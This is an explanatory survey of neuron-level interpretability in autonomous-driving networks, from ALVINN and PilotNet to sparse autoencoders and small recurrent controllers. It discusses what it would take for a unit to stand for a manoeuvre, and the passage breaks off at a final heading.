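# Neuron-level interpretability of autonomous-driving models

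## How driving networks work and what it means for a unit to stand for a manoeuvre

Neuron-level interpretability examines the individual units in a neural network's hidden layers to explain what the network computes. In autonomous driving, researchers look for units, or combinations of units, whose activity correlates with something the car does, such as turning left, stopping or changing lane. The methods come mostly from research on image classifiers and language models, and researchers have applied them to driving networks ranging from controllers with 19 units to planners built on large image encoders. If they find such units, an engineer could check whether a car brakes because of the red light or because the car in front has stopped, and could perhaps correct a fault without retraining the whole network.

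### From sensors to a path

Engineers traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual order. A perception module detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds, a prediction module forecasts where they will move over the next several seconds, a planning module generates a path, and a control module converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. A person can read what passes between the modules. If the car brakes on an empty road, an engineer can check whether the list of detected objects includes a pedestrian who was not there. But the lists are also a bottleneck. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that planning modules can lose information that was in the original sensor data, and that perception modules may improve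 on detection metrics that have little to do with planning.

An end-to-end model is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a path or control commands for the car. Guan and colleagues also call a model end-to-end if it has distinct parts for detecting objects, mapping the road and forecasting traffic, as long as training couples those parts to the final driving task. Other end-to-end models have no readable stage between the image and the path, and searching for meaningful units is most useful in these models.

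Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a small planner with three inputs for their study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. The first input is one 512-by-512-pixel image from the front camera, which a pretrained image encoder turns into a 32-by-32 grid of vectors. The second is the ego state, the car's own recent motion, which consists of position, velocity and acceleration along two axes, recorded four times a second for the last four seconds, or 96 numbers in all. The third is the route command (many papers call it intent), the navigation system's instruction to go left, straight or right, written as three numbers of which one is 1 and the others are 0. The network combines the 99 numbers from the ego state and route command into a single vector of 384 numbers, the query. Four transformer blocks, processing stages in which one vector can draw on many others,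 then update the query with information from the image grid. The query therefore contains the route command before it receives any information from the image.

Engineers added the route command because the same view of a junction can call for three different actions. A network trained to imitate human drivers without being given their intended route gets contradictory examples. Conditional imitation learning removed the contradiction by including the command as an input. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes the method as mapping an image, the car's measurements and a high-level command directly to an action.

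Driving networks differ most in their outputs. Early ones output the current steering angle. Later ones output a path, usually as a list of future positions. Many current planners generate or look up a set of candidate paths, called proposals, score each one and pick the best. The planner of Gagvani and colleagues generates 50 proposals of 20 positions each, covering the next five seconds, and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. Hydra-MDP, which Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) discuss in *Driving the Wrong Way*, scores a fixed set of paths instead.

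The type of output affects what a "left-turn unit" could be. If a network outputs a steering angle, a left turn appears only as a leftward angle that may persist for some seconds, whereas a five-second path can contain most of the turn. In a planner that generates proposals and scores them, a unit can contribute to a turn by bending the proposals leftward or by improving the scores of those that already go left. If the planner chooses from a fixed vocabulary of paths, the unit can change only their scores.

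### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the network receives a recorded drive and plans a path at each moment. Researchers measure how far each planned path is from the one the human driver took. The next frame comes from the recording regardless of the plan. In a closed-loop test, a simulator or a real car carries out the plan, so the car's actions change what the camera records next. Some benchmarks fall between the two, checking a planned path for collisions and rule-breaking while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording.

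Open-loop and closed-loop tests differ widely. Guan and colleagues explain that once a car drifts from the human's path, it enters situations that are rare in the training data, and its errors compound. An open-loop test doesn't capture this, because every new frame puts the car back where the human was. New architectures have often improved open-loop metrics, but *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that their closed-loop gains were much smaller than those from later changes to the representation and the training objective. Gagvani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the ego state alone, with no view of the road, was enough for high open-loop scores. This shortcut is plausible because a car already halfway round a corner will mostly keep turning.

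### Units, activations and layers

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The element that computes one such number is a unit, or neuron, and the number it gives for a particular input is its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small case. Three units in one layer have the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit in the next layer has a weight for each of them, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and computes

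$$(0.34 \times 0.2) + (-0.02 \times 0.4) + (1.01 \times 0.6) = 0.666$$

A function called ReLU then replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. Another unit in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is −3.018, so its activation is 0. Researchers say the first unit fires on this input and the second does not.

In convolutional networks, which are common for images, a unit is a filter that passes over the image and produces a map of numbers, one for each position. To describe the unit's activation for a whole frame, a researcher has to reduce the map to one number, such as its maximum.

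Only some of the vectors inside a network have coordinates worth treating as units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for places where the architecture makes individual coordinates special, as ReLU does by acting on each number separately. The vector that passes from block to block in a transformer has no such special coordinates. One could mix its coordinates with an invertible transformation and undo the mixing in the weights that follow, and the network would compute exactly the same outputs. The 384-number query described above looks like this kind of vector, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything on its own.

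### Why one unit can respond to several things

Even where coordinates are special, a unit often responds to things that seem unrelated. The standard example is a unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call this polysemanticity, whatever the cause.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have units. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training toy networks to pass five features of differing importance through a layer with only two dimensions, varying how often each feature was present. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all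 five, arranged in a pentagon.

This arrangement makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is fully present, its two neighbours also register at about a third of full strength. A ReLU with a small negative offset can remove false readings of that size, provided the features seldom occur together. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

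If planners pack features in this way, a unit that is active in left turns may well also be active for something unrelated. It is hard to say how likely this is for turning and braking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Braking and turning are common in city driving, so by that reasoning a planner would be much less likely to pack them together than a rare manoeuvre such as a swerve around a fallen load.

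Superposition is now in dispute. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, Cammarata included, misread its classic examples. Cammarata now thinks the unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts detects a V-shaped contour they share. Cammarata also estimates, from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a unit's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

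Other recent work on language models tends to support Cammarata's view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared units with learned features and found that units are as sparse a basis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that most units have one function or one dominant function, though some are genuinely polysemantic. The most useful idea for driving comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, in which Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a unit contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One of their units fires for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name John. They found a unit contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

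None of these studies was done on a driving network, but their results make it unwise to assume that single units in a planner can't be interpreted. A unit that fires at both left turns and zebra crossings looks polysemantic, but it may have the same effect in both cases, which is to lower the car's speed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who expect superposition usually do not read the units directly. They train a small added network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild a layer's activations from a code in which only a few coordinates are active at a time. Let $x$ be the vector of activations in the chosen layer for one input. In the basic version

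$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x), \qquad x' = W_{dec}\,z$$

where $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are matrices of learned weights. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $W_{enc}\,x$ and sets the rest to zero, which leaves a code $z$ with at most $k$ active coordinates. The matrix $W_{dec}$ then has to rebuild the activations from those few. Training adjusts both matrices to make the loss

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2$$

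small on average over many inputs, while the driving network stays frozen. Gagvani and colleagues used a code of 384 coordinates with $k = 24$, and added a ReLU so that no coordinate is negative. Nothing in the loss refers to turns or brakes. The hope is that an autoencoder restricted to a few pieces per input will settle on pieces that recur in traffic, and that a person will be able to name some of them. Variants change the sparsity rule or constrain the matrices, and inserting an SAE can cost the planner some accuracy.

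Each coordinate of $z$ is a sparse feature. Like a unit, it gives one number per input, so a researcher can sort frames by that number and look at the highest. Many papers call it a neuron for that reason. However, it belongs to the SAE, not the driving network. It corresponds to a column of $W_{dec}$, which is a direction across all the layer's coordinates, and raising the feature by 1 adds that column to $x'$. Training a second SAE on the same layer with a different $k$ may produce different features, but it doesn't change the planner's units.

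### Four things that go with one left turn

A car approaches a traffic light where it has to turn left. With invented but ordinary timings, the half-minute might go like this:

| Seconds | What the car does | Route command | Light in view | Speed | Yaw rate (change of heading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | brakes towards the line | left | red | falling | 0 |
| 6–16 | waits | left | red | 0 | 0 |
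| 16–18 | pulls into the junction | left | green | rising | 0 |
| 18–22 | swings through 90 degrees | left | none | low | about 0.4 radians per second |
| 22–26 | drives off along the new road | straight | none | rising | 0 |

The left turn is a manoeuvre, an action that extends over time, here from second 16 to second 22. Yaw rate and speed are kinematic quantities, which have a value at every instant. The red light is a visual cue, and the route command is an input from outside the scene.

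A unit that tracks yaw rate would fire from second 18 to 22, but it would also fire where a country road bends left and the driver makes no turn. A unit that detects red lights would fire for the first 16 seconds and not during the turn. A unit that copies the route command would fire for 22 seconds, including 16 when the car is braking or standing still. Yet if a researcher labels the whole clip "left turn", as is tempting with long recordings, all three units will correlate with left turns.

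Motzkus and Bernhard found a clear case, in recorded drives, of a feature responding to a cue for a manoeuvre that the planner did not choose. The sparse feature, which they call neuron 162, fires for yellow road markings at left turns. In the scene they analyse, it is strongly active and lowers the score of the straight path, but the planner still goes straight on. The feature seems to represent the possibility of turning left rather than the turn itself.

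### Four claims of rising strength

The phrase "left-turn neuron" can mean any of the following:

1. The unit's activity correlates with left turns.
2. The unit is selective for left turns: it is active in them and in little else.
3. Ablating the unit impairs left turns.
4. Amplifying the unit produces left turns.

Ablation means setting a unit or sparse feature to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measuring how the output changes. The choice between zero and the average matters for an ordinary unit. If its activation stays near 3 in all normal driving, zero is an unusual value, and that alone may disrupt the output. This is less of a problem for a sparse feature, which is at zero on most inputs anyway. Motzkus and Bernhard set features to their average and record the mean absolute change in each of the planner's scores, which shows the size of an effect but not its direction.

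Amplification means raising a unit or sparse feature by hand and measuring what changes. Papers usually call it steering, an unlucky word in a field about cars. Gagvani and colleagues replace the activation $z_i$ of feature $i$ with

$$z_i' = \max(0,\; z_i + \alpha s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is a scale based on how much the feature varies when it is active, and $\alpha$ goes up to 2. They then decode the altered code, run the rest of the planner and compare the new path with the old one.

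Experiments outside driving show that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict how much removing it will hurt performance. Meta AI (2020) describes class selectivity, a unit's preference for one type of image, and asks whether networks need such units. Often they seem not to need them. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) covers an experiment in which researchers deleted units selective for a class, such as cats, and performance hardly changed. But Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which removing a single "snow" unit lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. The frames where a unit fires most strongly, which papers often print, are no guide either. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a unit's causal effect.

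Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's role in a manoeuvre. If removing the unit makes the car wander on straight roads too, worse left turns are little evidence that the unit stands for turning left. A useful test therefore measures right turns and straight driving as well as left turns.

The effect of amplifying a unit can depend on context. In an image-generating network that Feucht and Bau discuss, activating "door" units at a chosen spot drew a door only where one made sense, so none appeared in the sky. A left-turn unit might likewise produce a turn at a junction and nothing on a motorway. That should not count as a failure, since a planner that one unit could send through a crash barrier would be worse. The natural correlation between a unit's activity and the car's path is also a weak guide to what amplifying the unit will do. Gagvani and colleagues compared the correlation with the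 effect of amplification for 270 sparse features on recorded drives. For the car's sideways displacement at the end of the path, the two had the same direction in 59.7% of features, though their sizes were fairly closely related (a correlation of 0.686 across features). For the curvature of the path, the directions matched in only 40.3%, when chance would give about 50%.

Each of the four claims is more ambitious than the last, but a unit can satisfy the fourth and fail the third if other units can do the same job without it. In an open-loop test, amplifying a unit can show that it bends the planned path left. In a closed-loop test, the car begins to turn, the next images show a side road or a kerb, and the planner may complete the turn, cancel it or steer off the road. Since a manoeuvre extends over time, only a closed-loop test can show that a unit produces one. Gagvani and colleagues ran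 only open-loop experiments, so their results apply only to plans.

### A unit that catches 90% of left turns

In an invented set of 1,000 frames, 100 show the car turning left. A unit is active in 90 of those 100 and in 60 of the other 900. It therefore fires in 90% of left-turn frames and under 7% of the rest, and the correlation between its firing and the turn is 0.70. Yet 60 of its 150 firings, or 40%, occur in frames without a left turn, even though most readers would accept it as a left-turn unit on the earlier figures. That share would be higher if left turns were rarer. With 10 left-turn frames in 1,000 and the same two rates, the unit would fire about 75 times, about 66 of them in frames without a left turn.

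Now add the route command to the same 1,000 frames:

| Route command | Turning left? | Frames | Unit active |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | yes | 90 | 90 |
| left | no (braking or waiting) | 60 | 60 |
| straight or right | yes (end of the turn) | 10 | 0 |
| straight or right | no | 840 | 0 |

The totals are unchanged, but the unit fires in every frame with a left command, whether the car is turning or stopped at the light, and in no other frame. Once the command is known, knowing whether the car is turning doesn't help predict the unit's activity, so the unit could just be a copy of the command input.

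Ablation and amplification would not necessarily reveal that a unit only copies the navigation command. If the rest of the planner receives the command only through this unit, ablating it would make the car miss its left turns, and amplifying it would make the car take turns that the navigation system did not command. The unit would satisfy the third and fourth claims because it does cause the turns, but it would carry no information about whether the junction is clear, where the side road lies or whether the turn has begun. The direct test is to hold the image and the ego state fixed and change only the command. This is one of several controls needed to support a claimed correspondence between a unit and a manoeuvre.

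Gagvani and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 9,000 recorded images. They fed each image to the planner with each of the three route commands and two artificial ego histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car cruising at about 6 metres per second. The route command alone accounted for 26.1% of the variance in the SAE code, the ego history for 24.0% and the image for 14.3%, with combinations of the three accounting for the rest. The code as a whole is therefore more than a copy of the command, although the command affects it more than the image does. These percentages pool all 384 features, so some individual features could still be pure copies. To find out whether a particular left-turn feature is one, someone would have to compute the same shares for that feature alone.

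## Hidden units in early networks that steer from camera images

The first networks that steered from camera images received neither a route command nor a record of the car's own motion, so none of their units could copy either. They also did much less than a modern planner, only keeping the vehicle on the road while a person or a separate program decided where to turn.

### ALVINN's road filters

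ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's 1989 paper *ALVINN* describes a first version with 1,217 inputs: the 960 pixels of a 30-by-32 camera image, 256 readings from a laser range finder, and one number carried over from the previous image, which indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, each of which fed all 46 outputs.

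Pomerleau's network had 46 outputs. One tracked the road's brightness, and the other 45 formed a row of steering directions from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right. Pomerleau trained the network to produce a hill of activation along this row, peaking at the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. The output for that curvature had a target of 1.00, the outputs on either side had targets of 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 with increasing distance, and the rest had a target of zero. On the road, the van followed the highest output. This coding makes the hidden units easier to study because the weights from a unit to the row show which directions it supports.

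Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images. On new simulated images, it chose a direction within two places of the correct one about 90% of the time. It also drove the real van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

The features that the hidden units learned to detect depended on the training roads. When all the roads had the same width, a typical unit detected a road in one to three particular positions. One unit responded to roads slightly left and slightly right of centre and raised the outputs for both a slight left and a slight right, so the network needed other units to determine the steering direction. When the roads varied in width, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of the road. It raised a wide range of outputs because the same left edge calls for different steering on narrow and wide roads.

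### Measuring what each hidden unit contributes

Three years later, Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), used a much smaller network, with 960 inputs, 4 hidden units and 30 steering outputs. It could learn from a person's driving in under five minutes, and it drove on real roads at up to 55 miles per hour. Four hidden units are few enough to study completely, but Pomerleau found that inspecting their weights by eye gave only a rough idea of what they did. The thesis therefore introduced a second method, sensitivity analysis, which is also the subject of a conference paper by Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993), *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*.

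The analysis uses images in which the road's position $p$ and heading $h$ vary systematically. For each image, Pomerleau recorded the activation $a_j$ of hidden unit $j$, which lies between −1 and 1, and looked up the weight from that unit to the output $c$ for the correct direction. The product

$$C_j(p,h) = a_j(p,h)\; w_{j,\,c(p,h)}$$

is the unit's contribution to the correct output. Because ALVINN has only one hidden layer, setting the unit to zero would change that output's summed input by exactly this amount. The analysis therefore gives the same information as an ablation at every road position.

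One unit supported left turns, driving straight and, weakly, extreme right turns. It had positive weights from the left side of the image and to the left-turn outputs, and its activation was positive for roads on the left and negative for roads on the right. Its activation was also negative on roads that called for driving straight, and its weights to the outputs near straight ahead were negative, so the product was positive and supported driving straight. It supported extreme right turns in the same way. A researcher who looked only at the images where the unit was most active would have missed its support for driving straight and for right turns.

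In another network, hidden units 1 and 3 raised the correct output, while units 2 and 4 lowered it at almost every road position. Pomerleau repeated the calculation for a wrong output, 15 places along the row from the correct one, and found that units 2 and 4 helped by suppressing it, especially on roads that needed a shallow turn. Unit 2 was active for a wide range of roads, so its activity alone would have revealed little about its function.

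The method also exposed a fault in a network that Pomerleau trained on a stretch of road with no left turns. The network's weight diagram looked normal, but the analysis showed that it strongly suppressed the correct direction whenever the road required a left turn.

Few later studies of driving networks could explain every hidden unit so fully. In ALVINN, though, a "left turn" is only a steering direction for one image. A unit that supports steering left mostly indicates that the road lies to the left, either because the road bends left or because the van has drifted to the right on a straight road. At a fork, the 1989 network could oscillate between the two branches, and the 1992 system relied on a separate map-based program to choose which way to go at junctions.

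Sensitivity analysis is also hard to apply to deeper networks, where no single weight connects a unit to a steering direction. Pomerleau noted that the method works only if the input has important dimensions that a researcher can vary smoothly, such as the position of a road.

### PilotNet's feature maps

NVIDIA's 2016 network, first called DAVE-2 and later PilotNet, has a single output instead of ALVINN's row of output units. This output is the inverse of the turning radius, with negative values for left turns, zero for straight driving and positive values for right turns. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained the network on images from about 72 hours of human driving. They added shifted and rotated copies of the images so that the network would learn to return to the lane.

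In the network described by Bojarski and colleagues, a 66-by-200-pixel image passes through a fixed normalisation step, five convolutional layers with 24, 36, 48, 64 and 64 maps, and fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. The network has about 250,000 parameters, compared with roughly 4,000 weights in the four-unit ALVINN.

Bojarski and colleagues labelled the recordings by what the driver was doing and kept only the frames in which the driver stayed in a lane, discarding lane changes and turns. PilotNet was therefore trained only to follow a lane, including round bends, and there is little reason to expect it to have a unit for any other manoeuvre. On a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey, the real car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

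The evidence for meaningful units in PilotNet comes from the feature maps of its first two layers for two images. The maps show the outline of the road in an image of an unpaved road, but contain mostly noise for an image of a forest with no road. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to detect road outlines with the human steering angle as its only training signal.

The conclusion about PilotNet is plausible, and ALVINN offers a small precedent. When Pomerleau gave a version of ALVINN the raw red, green and blue images, it learned a weighting of the three colours close to the one he had designed by hand to make roads stand out. But two images are weak evidence for the conclusion about PilotNet, because early convolutional layers commonly respond to edges of many kinds, and a dirt road has a clear edge. It would have been useful to compare the maps with those from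 an untrained network, or with maps for edges irrelevant to steering.

### From feature maps to salient objects

A year later, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, presented a way to find the parts of an image that most influence PilotNet's steering. It works down from the last convolutional layer:

1. Average the maps in each layer. The 64 maps of the fifth layer become one map of 1 by 18 numbers.
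2. Scale that map up to the size of the fourth layer's maps, 3 by 20.
3. Multiply it, position by position, by the fourth layer's average map.
4. Scale the result up again and multiply it by the third layer's average, then do the same with the second and the first.
5. Scale the last result up to the size of the input image and adjust its values to run from 0 to 1.

A region is bright in the final mask only if the average activation there is high in every layer. On recorded images, the mask highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. Where the road had no markings, it highlighted parked cars or roadside grass.

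Bojarski and colleagues then checked whether these regions control the steering. They defined the salient area as all pixels where the mask exceeded a threshold, and widened it by 30 pixels. In 200 images, they shifted only this area sideways, then only the rest of the image, then the whole image. The median change in steering was nearly as large for the salient area alone as for the whole image, and it grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

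This is causal evidence, though the widening makes the test easier to pass. PilotNet's input is only 66 pixels high, so a 30-pixel margin can cover much of the image. Shifting randomly placed areas of the same size would have been a stricter comparison.

The method locates evidence in the image, but it cannot identify which unit drives a manoeuvre because its first step averages the units' activations. Suppose that two maps in the fifth layer are both active at the left kerb, and that one makes the network steer left and the other makes it steer right. Swapping their activations would change the steering but not the average or the mask. The mask also leaves out the fully connected layers, which later researchers replaced with recurrent controllers small enough to examine unit by unit. The shifting test changed pixels, not individual units, so any number of units could have produced the effect.

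### Counting active units

Software engineers took an interest in hidden units for a different reason. A good test suite for ordinary software runs as much of the code as possible, and *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a counterpart for neural networks called neuron coverage. For a set of test inputs $T$ and a network with units $N$, it is the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input:

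$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied this measure to Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving contest run by the online school Udacity. They scaled the activations within each layer, set the threshold at 0.2 and reduced each convolutional map to its average. All the tests were open-loop and used images from recorded drives.

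Tian and colleagues first tested whether coverage for a single image varies with the steering angle the network outputs. The rank correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. All three were statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ranks. Coverage also differed between left and right steering, and they classed the difference as negligible for Chauffeur and Rambo and small for Epoch.

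From the correlations between coverage and steering angle, Tian and colleagues inferred that different units fire for different outputs. Coverage can't establish this because it measures how many units fire, not which ones. If 300 units fire on left bends and a different 300 fire on right bends, coverage is the same for both, even though all 600 units are perfectly selective. Tian and colleagues did compare which units fire, but between altered copies of the same image, not between left and right steering. In Chauffeur's convolutional part, of the units active under at least one of two alterations, typically about half were active under only one.

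DeepTest was designed mainly to find faults. It added effects such as rain, fog and blur to recorded images, searched for combinations that raised coverage, and flagged cases where the steering strayed too far from the human driver's. The search raised coverage of Chauffeur's convolutional part from 46%, with 100 original images, to 88%. Across the three networks, it found thousands of faulty outputs.

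*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults attributed to coverage were more likely found by the search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, including two versions of NVIDIA's 2016 design that used Udacity's recordings. Only 2 of 64 correlations between coverage and the rate of successful attacks were strong and positive, and both were for a handwritten-digit classifier. For the standard version of the NVIDIA design, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30.

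Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest, and found that many of the driving scenes came out completely white but kept their original steering labels. Coverage also depends heavily on the chosen threshold. In the standard NVIDIA network, the original images covered 78% of the units at a threshold of 0, 13% at 0.2 and less than 1% at 0.75. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

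Newer measures drop the threshold, which causes other problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a 2023 measure, which uses the variance of each unit's activation and the covariance between units, can fall when engineers add tests. For example, a unit with activations of 10 and −10 has a variance of 100, but adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

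### Labelling single units

Coverage treats all units as interchangeable, whereas Network Dissection labels each unit individually. It compares where the unit responds most strongly across many images with regions that people have outlined and named, such as sky or car. Fong's *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced a related method, Net2Vec, which looks for combinations of units that encode a concept. Both methods come from research on general image networks.

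In a driving network, labels of this kind would name visual cues, such as lane markings or brake lights, so a researcher would still have to measure how the labelled unit affects the car's path.

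## Small recurrent controllers whose neurons can be read one by one

Labels for visual features do not show how a driving network turns those features into steering. Researchers at TU Wien, IST Austria and MIT addressed this by making the steering part of the network so small that a person can plot every neuron's activity. Most of their controllers have 11 to 30 neurons. The controllers are also recurrent, so a neuron's activation depends on earlier moments as well as the current image and could in principle track a manoeuvre from start to finish.

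### Parking with a worm's reflex circuit

The group's first controllers copied part of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped the reflex circuit that makes the worm move forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) kept the circuit's wiring, learned new parameters for it in a simulator and used it to park a real wheeled robot.

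Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, examined the parking circuit neuron by neuron. It has 11 neurons joined by 28 synapses. It receives a start signal and the robot's position and orientation, but no camera images. The neuron AVA was highly active while the robot turned right, and AVB was active while it turned left. But Hasani and colleagues had connected AVA to the motor neuron for right turns and AVB to the one for left turns, so the wiring explains much of this correspondence. The robot also followed one fixed route with one left turn and one right turn, so AVA's activity could equally well mark a place on the route.

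### Nineteen neurons between the camera and the steering wheel

The group then moved from the robot to a full-size car. *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) introduced the neural circuit policy (NCP), which keeps the worm's arrangement of layers but not its exact wiring. Much of the detail is in Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020).

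A camera image of 200 by 78 pixels first passes through five convolutional layers and a small linear stage, which reduce it to 32 numbers. The controller turns these into a single output, the curvature of the path that the car should follow. It has 253 synapses and four layers:

- 32 sensory neurons hold the numbers that come from the image.
- 12 interneurons receive signals from the sensory neurons.
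- 6 command neurons receive signals from the interneurons and from one another, which makes the controller recurrent.
- 1 motor neuron combines signals from the command neurons into the output.

Papers call this a 19-neuron controller because they leave out the sensory neurons, which only hold inputs.

A program chooses the connections between layers at random, and each is equally likely to be excitatory or inhibitory. No one assigned a neuron to left turns, so if an interneuron responds to left bends, it learned to do so in training. This makes the finding more interesting than the one from the parking robot.

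Hasani trained the convolutional layers and the controller together to imitate human driving. In an open-loop test on recorded drives around Boston, the NCP had a mean squared error of 3.22, about the same as the 3.17 of a larger, 64-neuron LSTM (long short-term memory, a common type of recurrent network). A fully connected version of the NCP had an error of 5.18, but errors varied so much across the ten test sets that this gap is weak evidence that sparse wiring improves accuracy.

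### A time constant that depends on the input

The neurons in an NCP are liquid time-constant (LTC) neurons, whose equations come from models of biological nerve cells. In the notation of Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, slightly simplified, the activation $x_i$ of neuron $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = g_i\,(e_i - x_i) + \sum_j g_{ji}\,\sigma(a_{ji}y_j + b_{ji})\,(e_{ji} - x_i)$$

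Here $y_j$ is the activation of another neuron or an input. The function $\sigma$ ranges from 0 to 1 and determines how far the synapse from $j$ to $i$ is open. An open synapse pulls $x_i$ towards $e_{ji}$ with strength up to $g_{ji}$. If all synapses are closed, only the first term remains, and it pulls $x_i$ back to a resting value $e_i$ with strength $g_i$.

Collecting the terms that contain $x_i$ gives the neuron's time constant, which determines how slowly it responds:

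$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{g_i + \sum_j g_{ji}\,\sigma(a_{ji}y_j + b_{ji})}$$

A neuron with a $g_i$ of 0.5 per second and one synapse with a maximum strength of 2 per second has a time constant of 2 seconds when the synapse is closed and 0.4 seconds when it is fully open. It therefore responds five times as fast when the synapse is fully open. "Liquid" refers to this change in the time constant. In the older continuous-time recurrent neural network (CT-RNN), each neuron's time constant stays the same whatever the input.

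### Single neurons on bends and straight roads

A researcher can plot the activation and time constant of each neuron in an NCP. Hasani plotted both along the car's route for five selected neurons. In the real-car tests, the network steered a Toyota Prius through laps of a private track at a constant 4.47 metres per second.

One interneuron became active on left bends. It also responded faster there, but this adds little evidence because the opening of its synapses affects both its activation and its time constant. The motor neuron's activation necessarily differed between bends and straight stretches because it is the network's output. Its response was slower on bends and roughly constant on straights.

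The interneuron is a reasonable candidate for a left-bend neuron, but the test was narrow. The laps all went counterclockwise, so they contained more left bending than right, and the network had learned from drives on the same track. The neuron might respond to something else the track's left bends share, such as a line of trees on the outside. Clockwise laps or a second track would help rule this out. The plots also show only a correlation, since Hasani did not silence the interneuron to see whether driving on left bends got worse.

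In IST Austria's press release *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), Hasani says that researchers can identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. At best, this applies only to the controller, which has 1,065 trainable parameters. The convolutional layers have 79,420, about 99% of the total, and they determine what the controller's 32 inputs represent.

The controller's 19 neurons probably have fewer than 19 distinct roles. Hasani computed the first principal component of the neurons' activations, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation. It accounted for 92% of the variation in the NCP, 60% in a CT-RNN and 51% in an LSTM. The NCP's component also took different values on bends and on straight roads. Hasani regards this as a sign that the NCP learned the basic elements of driving concisely. But the 92% figure also implies that most of the variation in the neurons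 is shared, with some rising as others fall. Many of them may carry versions of a single signal, namely how sharply the car is turning and in which direction.

### How closely neurons follow the steering

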